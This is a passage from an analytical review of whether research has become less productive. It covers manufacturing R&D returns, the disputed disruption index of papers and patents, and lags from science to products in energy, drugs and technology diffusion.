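*The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same sector. TFP growth in manufacturing fell from about 1.3 percent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022, even though companies spent more on research relative to their size. Lashkari and Pearce find that, across both industries and firms, a given percentage increase in R&D was associated with a larger productivity gain before 2007 than over the whole period to 2022.

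Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. Ando and colleagues remove changes that affect all firms in a given year, so they could find higher returns for individual firms while manufacturing as a whole stagnated. That doesn't explain why the two studies also disagree about individual firms. Until someone reconciles the studies, the claim that companies' research has become more effective is much less secure than the claim that it produces more patents.

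### Do markets still reward better firms?

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that markets have become worse at turning ideas into growth. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker, another makes 200, and each employs half of a town's bakers, so the average is 150. If the better bakery expands to employ 70 percent of the bakers, the average rises to 170 without any new idea.

Ryan Decker and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, find that this process has weakened. The average US firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders as they once did.

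The essay also draws on a 2025 version of the Fort study, in which the stock market value of the average new patent had fallen. Asterisk takes this to mean that companies earn less from inventions that are as good as ever. But investors would also value new patents less if the inventions had become less important.

Lashkari and Pearce find that the largest tenth of firms in each industry slowed down along with the rest. If the main problem were that laggards cannot catch up, these leaders should still be improving quickly. Complacent monopolists might slow down too, but they would probably also cut their research, and research spending relative to size broadly rose.

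The most productive firms, as opposed to the largest, did keep growing more productive. They are mostly small, so they add little to the total. Their small size gives the market explanation some support, since the most productive firms ought to expand. But firms move in and out of this group quickly, and many may not stay in it long enough to grow.

### Have funding and universities become worse?

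Ritter reports that the White House's science office appears to blame the slowdown on federal funding agencies and universities. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) makes a broader case that institutions are to blame. In the mid-twentieth century, industrial laboratories did much of the most important research. Universities have since taken on more of it, and academics advance by publishing papers that other academics cite, whether or not the results are useful. City Journal likewise argues that funders and journals favour safe, incremental projects.

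Grant applications take up nearly half of scientists' time, according to some studies that Works in Progress cites. If so, abolishing them would almost double the time left for research. That effect is about as large as the rough estimate for the burden of knowledge, but far smaller than an 18-fold fall. Grant applications also hardly affect chip companies, which pay for most of their own research, though these companies might suffer indirectly if universities gave them less new science to build on.

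The best evidence that institutions hold back discovery comes from what happens when eminent life scientists die unexpectedly. Their collaborators publish less, while newcomers enter the field and produce unusually influential work. Evidently the field still had good ideas to find, and something about its leadership had discouraged outsiders from looking for them. But eminent scientists may have had the same effect a century ago. An obstacle can explain a decline in research productivity only if it has grown worse, and there is less evidence that this one has.

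### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once, but they differ in what else ought to be happening:

| Explanation | What should also happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | People with broader expertise produce far more | Inventors have narrowed, but the effect on output is unknown |
| Fishing out | Old topics fade and new ones revive output | Topics in economics rise and fade |
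| Worse institutions | Output recovers when funding or career rules change | Newcomers do well after eminent scientists die |
| Weaker competition | Invention holds up, but the best firms fail to expand | Patents per dollar rose, but large leaders slowed too |

*The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorts 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of the literature grows, peaks and then declines, as if economists were using up the easy questions. But the field as a whole keeps growing, because new topics replace the old ones. In the same way, new technologies may make up for declines in old ones, such as corn breeding.

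The total number of articles doesn't measure progress, however. It also grew more slowly than the number of authors, at 3.2 percent a year compared with 4.7 percent, so articles per author fell by almost two-thirds over the 70 years. Aghion and colleagues think this is partly because economists increasingly publish in journals outside the sample.

Fishing out and the burden of knowledge lower growth in the same way in Jones's formula. Studying new topics also cannot separate their effects, because a young field has both plenty of easy discoveries left and little for a newcomer to learn.

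A new instrument in an old field would be a better test. A much more powerful telescope gives astronomers new things to find without reducing what they must know to understand them. If discoveries per astronomer then rise sharply, the shortage of easy discoveries was probably the main constraint. If they hardly rise, the burden of knowledge becomes a more likely explanation.

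## Are papers and patents breaking less with past work?

New research can replace the work it started from or add to it. The disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption), uses citations to estimate which of the two a paper or patent has done. Its average has fallen steeply since 1945, and many people took the fall as a sign that science is running out of breakthroughs. In 2026 a dispute began over whether most of the fall happened.

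### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups, usually over the five years after publication:

- F is the number that cite the focal paper (the one they are scoring) but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

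disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite only the focal paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The idea is that once a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers have no reason to cite that work. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced Linus Pauling's triple helix, scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

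The formula fails when a database is missing a paper's reference list. The database then can't show any later paper citing those references, so B and R are both zero. In the example, all eight papers that cite the focal paper would count towards F, giving a score of 8/8 = 1. A paper with missing references gets this maximum score even if it has only one citation.

### A falling average and a steady number of breakthroughs

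Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored the disruptiveness of 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They repeated the analysis on four other databases, which brought the total to 45 million papers. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications.

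However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. If a field publishes 50 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, its average score falls even though it breaks with past work as often as before. By this count, science still produced about as many breakthroughs a year, but fewer per paper and probably fewer per researcher.

Park and colleagues doubted that the decline came from a shortage of easy ideas, because it looked similar in every field and easy ideas are unlikely to run out everywhere at once. But a fault common to all the records would also produce similar declines everywhere.

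They also found that, over time, titles used fewer distinct words relative to the total number of words. This is weaker support than it seems, because that ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows and common words recur.

### The exchange of August 2026

*Nature*, which had published the 2023 study, published a critique of it by Vincent Holst and colleagues on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) had already set out the main objection. A bug in plotting software had removed the highest scores from the 2023 study's charts of how scores were distributed. About 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents that scored exactly 1 were missing from the charts but included in the averages.

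Most works that scored 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents for random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. These works made up a larger share of the older literature, so they raised the early averages most. Without the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappears for papers and becomes much smaller for patents.

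Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the sampled papers came from the wrong database. The 2023 study relied mainly on Web of Science, which is not openly available, while Holst and colleagues sampled from SciSciNet, a free alternative. Park and colleagues found 48 of the sampled papers in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45. They also estimate that a fifth of the critics' SciSciNet data is not research. That fifth includes editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references for a database to omit.

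This is a good answer for papers, because a fault in SciSciNet may not exist in Web of Science. It is less helpful for patents, because both sides took their patent data from the same public source.

Holst says that the critique also holds for a reconstruction of the Web of Science analysis, but Russell Funk told The Economist that the critics had reconstructed the analysis improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, decline to take sides but argue that open data would have made the claims much easier to test.

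### How much of the decline survives?

Park and colleagues also applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works with no references, to the 2023 data. They still found a decline of 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, describes the remaining decline as large.

The adjusted decline is much smaller than the original one, though. The averages for papers in the social and physical sciences had fallen by 0.48 and 0.36, so roughly a fifth of the decline remains for papers, and around half for patents. Missing references don't account for all of the difference, because the model also adjusts for other changes, such as the growth of teams. If the burden of knowledge makes work less disruptive by making teams larger, adjusting for team size removes part of a real effect.

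Park and colleagues point out that the decline of 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. Taken literally, this would mean that ordinary papers in 1945 were nearly as disruptive as Nobel-winning ones. More likely, scores from different periods are not comparable, or the index is poor at distinguishing great papers from ordinary ones. The decline is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers almost any difference would be.

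The two sides also disagree about a test in which a computer shuffles the citations at random. Each paper keeps its number of references and citations, but the links between papers become meaningless. Holst and colleagues find that the average score falls almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues answer that the shuffling preserves R, so the scores are bound to follow similar trends. They prefer a version of the index that leaves out R. This version falls in the real data but stays flat in the shuffled data.

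But that flat line is not very informative either. In shuffled data, a paper that cites the focal paper almost never also cites one of the focal paper's references, so the score is close to 1 in every year. The comparison therefore shows only that real citations are not random, which was already accepted.

Both sides have made concessions. The critics' 2024 title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while their title in *Nature* says the errors "can partially drive" it. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, told their university, VUB, that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline but does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

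Park and colleagues acknowledge the plotting error but say it affected only two panels of one figure. They also accept that how to measure disruption is still open to reasonable debate. They defend including works without references because some important papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really do cite nothing.

### Longer reference lists lower the score

Even perfect records would not make scores from different decades comparable. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the average falls automatically as reference lists get longer. An article in *Nature* had 7 references on average in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Their argument is easier to follow with the formula rearranged:

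disruption index = [(F − B) / (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R / (F + B)]

The first bracket compares the two groups of papers that cite the focal paper and always lies between −1 and 1, while the second has no upper limit. When papers cite more sources, the focal paper's references collect more citations from papers that don't cite the focal paper, so R grows. F + B grows more slowly because a later paper can cite the focal paper only once, however long its reference list is.

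In the earlier example, R was 2 and the score was 0.4. If reference lists become seven times as long and R rises to 14, the score falls to (6 − 2)/22, or about 0.18. The same six papers still cite the focal paper without its references, so its influence on the people who used it hasn't changed.

Petersen and colleagues tested this with articles from the journal *PNAS*, which published some in a longer online format with more references. They report that longer reference lists lowered the scores. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for reference lists and other changes, and found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005. They regard the changes in disruptiveness as small enough to be noise.

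This result does not show what happened before 1995, when the 2023 study found the steepest falls. Petersen and colleagues also left out articles with fewer than ten references, which avoids most errors in the records but may exclude some of the most original papers.

The length of a reference list is poor evidence of how much its author had to learn. Lists may have grown because authors now have more earlier work to take into account, which would be a sign of the burden of knowledge. But online search has also made sources easier to find, and online journals have less reason to save space.

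### Patents with a missing past

The patent records have a more specific fault. The database begins in 1976, so the 2023 study left out citations to earlier patents. One patent from 1980 cites 13 others, published between 1958 and 1974, but none of these citations appear in the study's data. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, calculate that 38 percent of patents from 1980 appear to have no references when the older citations are left out, compared with fewer than 2 percent when they are included.

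Restoring them lowers the average score in 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09 and removes 88 percent of the decline up to 2010. Macher and colleagues also add citations to patent applications, which became common after a change in US law. With both corrections, the average falls only slightly between 1980 and 2016 and is fairly stable from 2005.

This also weakens the reply to Holst. The critics' model adjusts only for patents with no recorded references. A patent from 1980 that cites ten patents from the 1960s and one from 1977 has one recorded reference, so the model treats its record as complete and its score is probably too high. The 0.155 decline that Park and colleagues find with this model is larger than the average score for 1980 in the corrected data. The two analyses use different samples and adjustments, but it is hard to see how a decline that large could be real.

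With the corrections, Macher and colleagues also find that the number of highly disruptive patents, those scoring above 0.75, more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. The 2023 study found a steady number, possibly because a fall in errors offset this rise. But total patenting grew even faster than the number of highly disruptive patents, so their share probably still fell.

### A hundred other studies

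The original authors, Park, Leahey and Funk, also argue that too many studies agree with them for the decline to be an error. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and the large majority report a decline. The team looked for studies that cited any of four well-known papers on disruption, two of which Funk had co-written, and included those that found no decline.

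There is less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. Twenty of them used the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and another seven used SciSciNet, which was built from it. If longer reference lists lower the score, they lower it in every database, so a hundred studies of citations could share the same bias.

Studies that don't rely on citation data are more valuable here. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of the wording of US patents, in which average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies find that firms displace their rivals less often than they used to. This could be because ideas have become less disruptive, or because large companies have become better at keeping competitors out.

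Evidence from consumer products is less convincing. In a study of mobile phones, the earliest lines from all four manufacturers were their most disruptive. The first products in any dataset have few predecessors to resemble, a problem similar to the one with patents from 1980. The inventory also includes Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Missing references cannot explain the declines there, but those declines are weak evidence about science.

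The index rose in some areas, including fetal surgery and, in one study, AI research after 2014. Wu and colleagues argue that a fault in the index alone would not produce such a pattern. The pattern does count against the idea that the index measures only errors. But a general bias could still push down every field's average, even if fast-changing fields rose despite it.

### Is the burden of knowledge involved?

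A heavier burden of knowledge might make disruptive work rarer, because researchers who know only part of a field are less likely to overturn it. The 2023 study tested a version of this idea by comparing disruption scores with the number of earlier papers or patents in each field. In fields where more knowledge had accumulated, patents were less disruptive, as expected, but papers were more disruptive.

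Park and colleagues suggest that disruption scores depend on how much of the available knowledge people use. Papers and patents increasingly cite the same few works, their authors' own work and older work, and all three trends are associated with lower scores. This would be consistent with narrower expertise. For patents, though, part of the apparent increase in the age of cited work comes from when the records begin. If they begin in 1976, a patent from 1980 cannot appear to cite anything more than four years old.

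The burden of knowledge also doesn't easily explain the timing of the decline. Scores for papers fell steeply from 1945 to 1970 and more slowly afterward, even though knowledge kept accumulating and teams kept growing. John Walsh, a science policy specialist, said in a *Nature* news story republished by Portside that any explanation for the fall also has to account for this levelling off.

The burden of knowledge could most directly make research less disruptive by forcing narrow specialists to work in larger teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology while large teams develop existing ideas. But Petersen and colleagues find that the link between team size and disruption is tiny once they allow for longer reference lists, and that it turns positive for teams of eight or more authors.

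Earlier results looked stronger because they ranked papers by percentile. Most disruption scores are so close to zero that a trivial difference can move a paper past millions of others. Even a reliable link between team size and disruption would not show whether large teams make work less disruptive or take on projects that build on earlier work.

The evidence on age has a similar weakness. Haochuan Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that scientists become less likely to produce highly disruptive papers as their careers go on, which matches the lower scores that Kaltenberg and colleagues found for older inventors. But Cui and colleagues measured age from a scientist's first publication, so someone who starts at 31 has the same career age in their first year as someone who starts at 23. Their result suggests that having too few newcomers would reduce disruption, but not that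 starting later would.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that such results describe only citation habits. A paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it alone and one cites it with its references, but those three citations would not make it a breakthrough. They also identified the countries that Cui and colleagues had left unlabelled on a chart. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5 and 56 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for China. Scientists in all three countries had been publishing for about five years on average, so career length cannot explain the gap.

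Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones. The ranking makes it very hard to treat a high score as a sign of innovation when comparing countries. Comparisons within one field and country are less affected because citation habits are more alike, but comparisons across 65 years raise much the same problem.

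A growing burden of knowledge could even raise the score. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes an argument by Jens Newig and colleagues that high scores in the social sciences often come from missing citations, relabelled ideas and subfields that ignore each other. They have not tested these explanations, but narrow expertise could plausibly raise scores in this way. An economist who borrows a method from a psychology paper may not know the older psychology behind it and so cite only that paper, which makes the paper look more disruptive.

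## Does it take longer to turn science into working products?

A scientific result usually passes through four stages on its way to wide use. Someone turns it into an invention and applies for a patent, engineers build a working version, the maker tests it and may need a regulator's approval, and customers adopt it. The innovation lag ends when the product works or goes on sale, so faster adoption doesn't shorten it.

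Most studies time only part of this path, often in a single field:

| Part of the path | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|
| Scientific paper to patent | Energy technologies, and papers that scientists long ignored |
| One patent to the next | Individual American inventors, and inventors in different countries |
| Prototype to market | Six energy technologies |
| Testing and approval | Drugs |
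| Adoption | Technologies from the telegraph to mobile phones |

### Energy patents cite older science

The clearest lengthening is in energy. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, studied patent applications from 1970 to 2015 for "clean" and "dirty" ways of producing energy. They found the scientific papers that each application cited and calculated a lag for every pair of patent and paper:

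lag = year of the patent application − year the paper came out

The average lag for clean energy rose from about five years to about eight, and for dirty energy it more than doubled:

| Period | Clean: average lag in years | Clean: papers per patent | Dirty: average lag in years | Dirty: papers per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1989 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1990s | 5.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
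| 2000s | 6.8 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| 2010–2015 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 6.1 |

These figures leave out most energy patents because they cover only those that cite at least one paper the researchers could trace. About 4 percent of clean energy patents did so in the first period and 6 percent in the last. The share was even lower for dirty energy patents.

The lag also ends at the patent application, which may come well before a working machine. Inventors are supposed to put an invention into practice before they get a patent, but Perrons and colleagues accept that some do so far more fully than others. Adapting the invention to customers' needs and producing it in volume come even later.

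### Could the lag rise without any slowing?

A citation lag can rise simply because there are more old papers to cite. Suppose research on solar panels began in 1954, when engineers built the first prototype. A patent from 1975 could then cite papers up to 21 years old, while a patent from 2012 could cite papers up to 58 years old. Even if the number of papers grew 5 percent a year, so that recent papers always outnumbered old ones, the average age of the available papers would rise from about 9 years in 1975 to about 17 in 2012. Inventors who chose papers at random would therefore seem to take almost twice as long to use them in 2012 as in 1975.

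The method also counts every citation, not just the first. If a paper from 2000 leads to an invention in 2003, and another patent cites it as background in 2013, the lags are 3 and 13 years. Their average is 8 years, although the paper first led to an invention after 3.

Longer lists of citations could have a similar effect. A patent that would once have cited three papers, each five years old, might now also cite four classics that are eleven years old. Its average lag would rise from 5 years to 8.4, even though the inventor used the newest science as quickly as before. Perrons and colleagues think better search tools explain some of the growth in citations to papers, and the same tools would make old papers easier to find.

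But longer lists of cited papers can't be the whole explanation. Clean energy patents cited fewer papers in the 2010s than in the 2000s (7.5 each, down from 9.7), yet their average lag still rose by more than a year and a half.

The larger rise in dirty energy is a reason to suspect that the scientific literature is ageing. If scientific results were becoming harder to turn into inventions, dirty technologies should be affected less, because they depend less on science. Perrons and colleagues suggest that dirty technologies may rely more on older science. If fewer scientists were producing new work on burning coal, for example, inventors in that field would have to cite older papers however fast they worked.

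The study is therefore good evidence that energy inventors draw on older science than they used to, but only weak evidence that new science takes longer to reach them. A better test would measure the time from each paper's publication to its first citation in a patent, and compare papers from different years over the same number of years after publication. That would remove the effect of a growing stock of old papers.

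### Why published lags range from three years to ten

Other studies of the same stage give very different figures, mostly because they calculate the average differently. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million journal articles. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), about 6 years passed on average between an article and a patent that cited it directly. When the patent instead cited a paper that cited the original article, the whole gap was usually less than 20 years.

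The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, reports in *Global trends of technological knowledge diffusion* that the average time from an article's publication to its first citation in a patent is about 10 years. The average lag over all patent citations is shorter because it counts a paper once for each citation, which gives heavily cited papers more weight. Suppose that one paper gets its only patent citation after 20 years, while another gets 50 after 3 years. The average time to first citation is 11.5 years, but the average lag over all 51 citations is only 3.3 years.

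A short observation period lowers the figure further. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) describes a European Research Council report on projects it funded between 2007 and 2016. Papers from those projects that were cited in patents took an average of 3.7 years to be cited, and patents had cited work from 40 percent of the projects by the time of the report. The average could not yet include papers that will wait 20 years for their first citation.

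The measured lag also depends on whether a study uses the average or the most common value. If eight lags are 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 15 and 25 years, the average is 7.5 years and the most common is 3. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, use the most common lag and find that science takes about 3 years to spread from universities to firms. They track citations to scientific papers and do not require a patent.

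None of these figures shows a trend. Someone comparing the Research Council's 3.7 years with WIPO's 10 could conclude that the wait had nearly tripled or that it had fallen by almost two-thirds, depending on which figure they treated as earlier.

### Papers that scientists overlooked

However, one delay at the same stage became shorter. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other scientists ignore for years and then suddenly begin to cite. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, Van Raan (2016) measured how long it took for such papers to be first cited in a patent. The delay averaged 13.7 years and ranged from 1 year to 29. It fell by about five years between papers published in the early 1980s and those published in the early 1990s.

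Inventors may have become quicker to notice neglected science, perhaps because databases made it easier to find. But the average wait could also have fallen because newer papers had less time to be cited in patents. When van Raan published the study, a paper from 1980 had had 36 years to be cited and a paper from 1994 only 22. A 1994 paper that would wait 29 years could not have been in the sample. If waits were spread evenly over the years available, they would average 18 years for the older papers and 11 for the newer ones, a larger fall than van Raan found. Real waits are not spread so evenly, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the trend.

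Neglected papers are also a poor sample for judging science as a whole. The sample excludes results that everyone recognised immediately, even those that companies took a long time to use.

### The time between one patent and the next

Jones found that the gaps between an inventor's successive patents did not lengthen. This finding concerns a different step, and it suggests that inventions were not taking longer in the late twentieth century, unless inventors had begun working on more of them at once.

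Each invention could have taken more work even though the gaps held steady. The average patent had 35 percent more inventors by the end of the 1990s than in 1975. If each inventor was named on new patents as often as before, each patent took about 35 percent more of inventors' time. Larger teams seem to have kept the calendar time steady. This fits a growing burden of knowledge, but one that added work to each invention rather than delay.

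The gaps also leave out everything that happens after a patent application, including the whole of a drug's testing in people.

### How long drugs take to reach patients

Drug companies normally test a new drug in three phases. They first check its safety in a small group, then look for signs that it works, and finally compare it with another treatment or a placebo in a larger group. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then reviews the results.

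Clinical testing of new drugs in the US got longer between about 1980 and 2009, while regulatory review got shorter. *Pharmaceutical innovation in the 21st century*, which covers US approvals from 2000 to 2009, finds that the average review time fell by more than a year over 30 years, to a low of 1.2 years in 2005–2009. The fall followed a 1992 law that made drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews.

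Development times for approved drugs then seem to have levelled off. A study of 405 innovative drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 found a median clinical development time of 8.3 years, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. Individual drugs took from under 5 years to over 20, but the typical time was stable across the decade. Applied Clinical Trials' *New Centre for Medicines Research Report from Clarivate Indicates Drug Development Timelines* says that an industry factbook for 2020 reported the shortest timelines since 2013.

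*Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation 2021*, by the consultancy Deloitte, gives a less favourable picture, describing drug companies as still facing longer tr

 times and rising costs. The two findings are compatible. A drug approved in 2015 after eight years of testing began its trials in 2007, so if trials started to take longer after 2010, much of the delay would appear only in approvals from the late 2010s onwards. Trial figures also include failed drugs, which approval figures leave out.

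Development times for approved drugs leave out the many candidates that fail. IntuitionLabs reports that 47 percent of drugs get through the first phase of trials, 28 percent get through the second and 55 percent get through the third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 7 percent of the drugs that enter trials succeed, or one in 14. If the first three candidates for a disease fail, patients may wait decades for a treatment, even if the fourth takes only eight years to develop. A fall in the success rate would lengthen that wait without changing the development time of any approved drug.

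Clinical testing also takes up a minority of the full development time. Alacrita's *Drug Discovery* cites work at Bentley University that puts the average time from the founding scientific discovery to an approved drug at about 30 years. A trial programme of 8.3 years is a little over a quarter of that, and another year of testing would add only about 3 percent. The Bentley figure doesn't show whether the total time has increased, though.

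### Why did clinical testing get longer?

*Pharmaceutical innovation in the 21st century* attributes some of the increase in drug development times to companies' shift toward drugs for cancer and for the brain and nervous system. Cancer drugs took an average of 6.9 years to develop, and brain and nervous system drugs took an average of 8.1 years.

A change in the mix of drugs can raise the average time even if no kind of drug takes longer. Suppose brain drugs take 8 years and all other drugs take 5. If brain drugs grow from 10 percent of approvals to 30 percent, the average rises from 5.3 years to 5.9. A fair comparison would follow drugs for the same disease over time.

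The delay could still be a sign that science has become harder, depending on why companies turned to brain diseases. If they did so because they already had good drugs for easier conditions, the change in mix is itself a kind of fishing out, but not if they did so because an ageing population made drugs for brain diseases more profitable.

Larger trials are another likely cause. The number of patients a trial needs depends on the square of the benefit it is trying to detect:

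patients needed ∝ 1 / (size of the benefit)²

If a new drug's advantage over its comparison is half as large, the trial therefore needs about four times as many patients. If a company recruits 25 patients a month, a trial of 300 takes a year to fill and a trial of 1,200 takes four. The company can recruit faster by adding hospitals to the trial, but this costs more and each new hospital takes time to set up. IntuitionLabs reports that nearly 90 percent of clinical trials miss their original timelines, largely because of trouble recruiting patients.

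Good existing drugs make this problem worse, since a new drug has to beat them instead of a placebo. Scannell and colleagues also proposed them as one cause of the rising cost of drugs. But this delay comes from the success of earlier medicine, and better-educated researchers would not recruit patients any faster.

Regulation is the hardest cause to isolate. The FDA reviews drugs much faster than it used to, and its current goals are 6 months for priority drugs and 10 months for others. Waiting for a decision is therefore not what slowed drug development. But regulation could still have slowed it, because regulators can ask for larger or longer trials before the review begins, and that time counts as clinical testing.

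Habit may also have contributed to the delay. Deloitte notes that new trial designs and digital tools existed before 2020, but companies had only experimented with them until the Covid-19 pandemic pressed them to move faster. If companies could have run trials faster before then, some of the delay had little to do with the science or the rules.

### From prototype to market in energy and farming

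Energy technologies need physical testing too, and some of them are much older than modern drugs. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reproduces dates from the International Energy Agency for six of them, with the country that was first to use each on a significant scale:

| Technology | Prototype | On the market | Years between | Further years to 1% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
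| Direct reduced iron (US) | 1909 | 1971 | 62 | 8 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 18 | 6 |
| Solar panels (Germany) | 1954 | 1983 | 29 | 25 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1978 | 21 | 10 |
| Lithium-ion car batteries (Norway) | 1979 | 2008 | 29 | 6 |
| LED lights (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | 10 | 10 |

The time to reach the market did not increase steadily across these six technologies. The oldest, a way of making iron without melting the ore, took the longest, and the newest was the quickest. Without those two, the wait ranges from 18 to 29 years and rises slightly, but that rise depends entirely on which four technologies remain.

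The table probably makes recent technology look quicker to reach the market than it is, because it can include only technologies that have already done so. A technology first built in 1992 that took as long as direct reduced iron would not go on sale until 2054. Lynn's sample of 20 innovations had the same bias.

Nuclear power also suggests that size and regulation don't fully determine the delay. A reactor is far larger than a solar panel and much more dangerous if it fails, yet nuclear power went from prototype to market in 18 years, while solar panels took 29. Governments badly wanted nuclear power in the 1940s and 1950s and paid for much of its development, whereas solar panels had to become cheap enough to compete. WIPO attributes the differences to cost, infrastructure, regulation and how easily a technology can be made in small units.

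Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. Breeders also have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests, and growing seasons limit how fast they can do this. Approval rules can still affect how fast a crop spreads once it is legal. Modified cotton covered 80 percent of South Africa's cotton land within five years, while reaching that share in the United States took about ten years. WIPO attributes the difference partly to South Africa's simpler approval process.

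### Is technological knowledge spreading faster?

WIPO's 2026 report is the strongest recent case for acceleration. For each invention, WIPO counts the years from the patent application to the first citation in a patent from another country. The average was about 2.8 years in the early 1970s and less than 2 by 2020. WIPO describes this as a halving, which would require a fall to 1.4 years. The figures in the report's text show only that the average fell by at least 29 percent.

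The decline paused from the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, when China and other newcomers were filing many patents that were not immediately available in English. WIPO attributes the long-term decline mainly to digital patent records, automatic translation and cheaper communication. By 2020, inventors were citing foreign patents about as quickly as domestic ones.

Some of the fall may come from the growth of patenting. WIPO looks for the first foreign citation within five years and leaves out inventions that don't receive one. If an invention gets a single citation at a random moment in those five years, the average wait is 2.5 years. If it gets two, the average wait for the first is 1.7 years, a third less, even though no inventor learns about foreign technology any sooner. *The changing geography of the international diffusion of technological knowledge*, a background paper for the report,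 suggests that this could matter. It counts about 94,000 citations by western European inventors to American patents in 1981–1990 and 2.6 million in 2011–2020. American patents also became much more numerous, so citations per patent grew much less.

In biopharma, which covers drugs and biotechnology, the lag was 5 percent shorter than average in 1970 and 10 percent shorter by the early 2000s, but in the 2010s it peaked at 25 percent longer than average. With the overall average at about 2 years, biopharma's lag rose from roughly 1.8 years to 2.5. It had been about 2.7 years in 1970, so that increase undid most of the decline of the previous three decades.

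Slow drug trials do not obviously explain the difference, because inventors can cite a patent long before anyone tests the drug in people. Biopharma inventors may have found it harder to build on each other's work, as the burden of knowledge would predict. Companies may also have begun to patent more kinds of invention that few foreign firms could use. WIPO does not identify the cause, and an eight-month difference in a citation measure is weak evidence for either explanation.

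Finished technologies now spread around the world much faster than they used to. The telegraph and the car took about four decades, on average, to reach a country. *How do new technologies diffuse?* (Fink and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. This comparison also favours recent inventions, because a technology invented after 2000 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years.

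Most of the 139 countries in WIPO's data are not advanced economies, and they used to get new technology decades after the richest countries did. Much of the improvement comes from poorer countries waiting less time for products that already exist elsewhere. That matters a lot to people there, but it doesn't mean that anyone is developing the products faster. A chatbot can reach almost every country within days of its release mainly because the internet, which took decades to build, is already in place.

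### Is the lengthening general?

Physical testing and regulation may not be the only causes of delay. They should lengthen lags only after the patent, but the rise in energy citation lags and the reversal in biopharma both appear before it, when inventors don't need anyone's approval to proceed. Both findings rest on citations, though, which can change for reasons unrelated to speed.

The strongest evidence that development takes longer comes from clinical testing of drugs, where companies and regulators record actual dates. But testing times for approved drugs were stable in the 2010s, and harder diseases and larger trials explain at least part of the earlier increase. Other fields that require extensive testing, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, have long lags, but the available dates do not show that they have grown.

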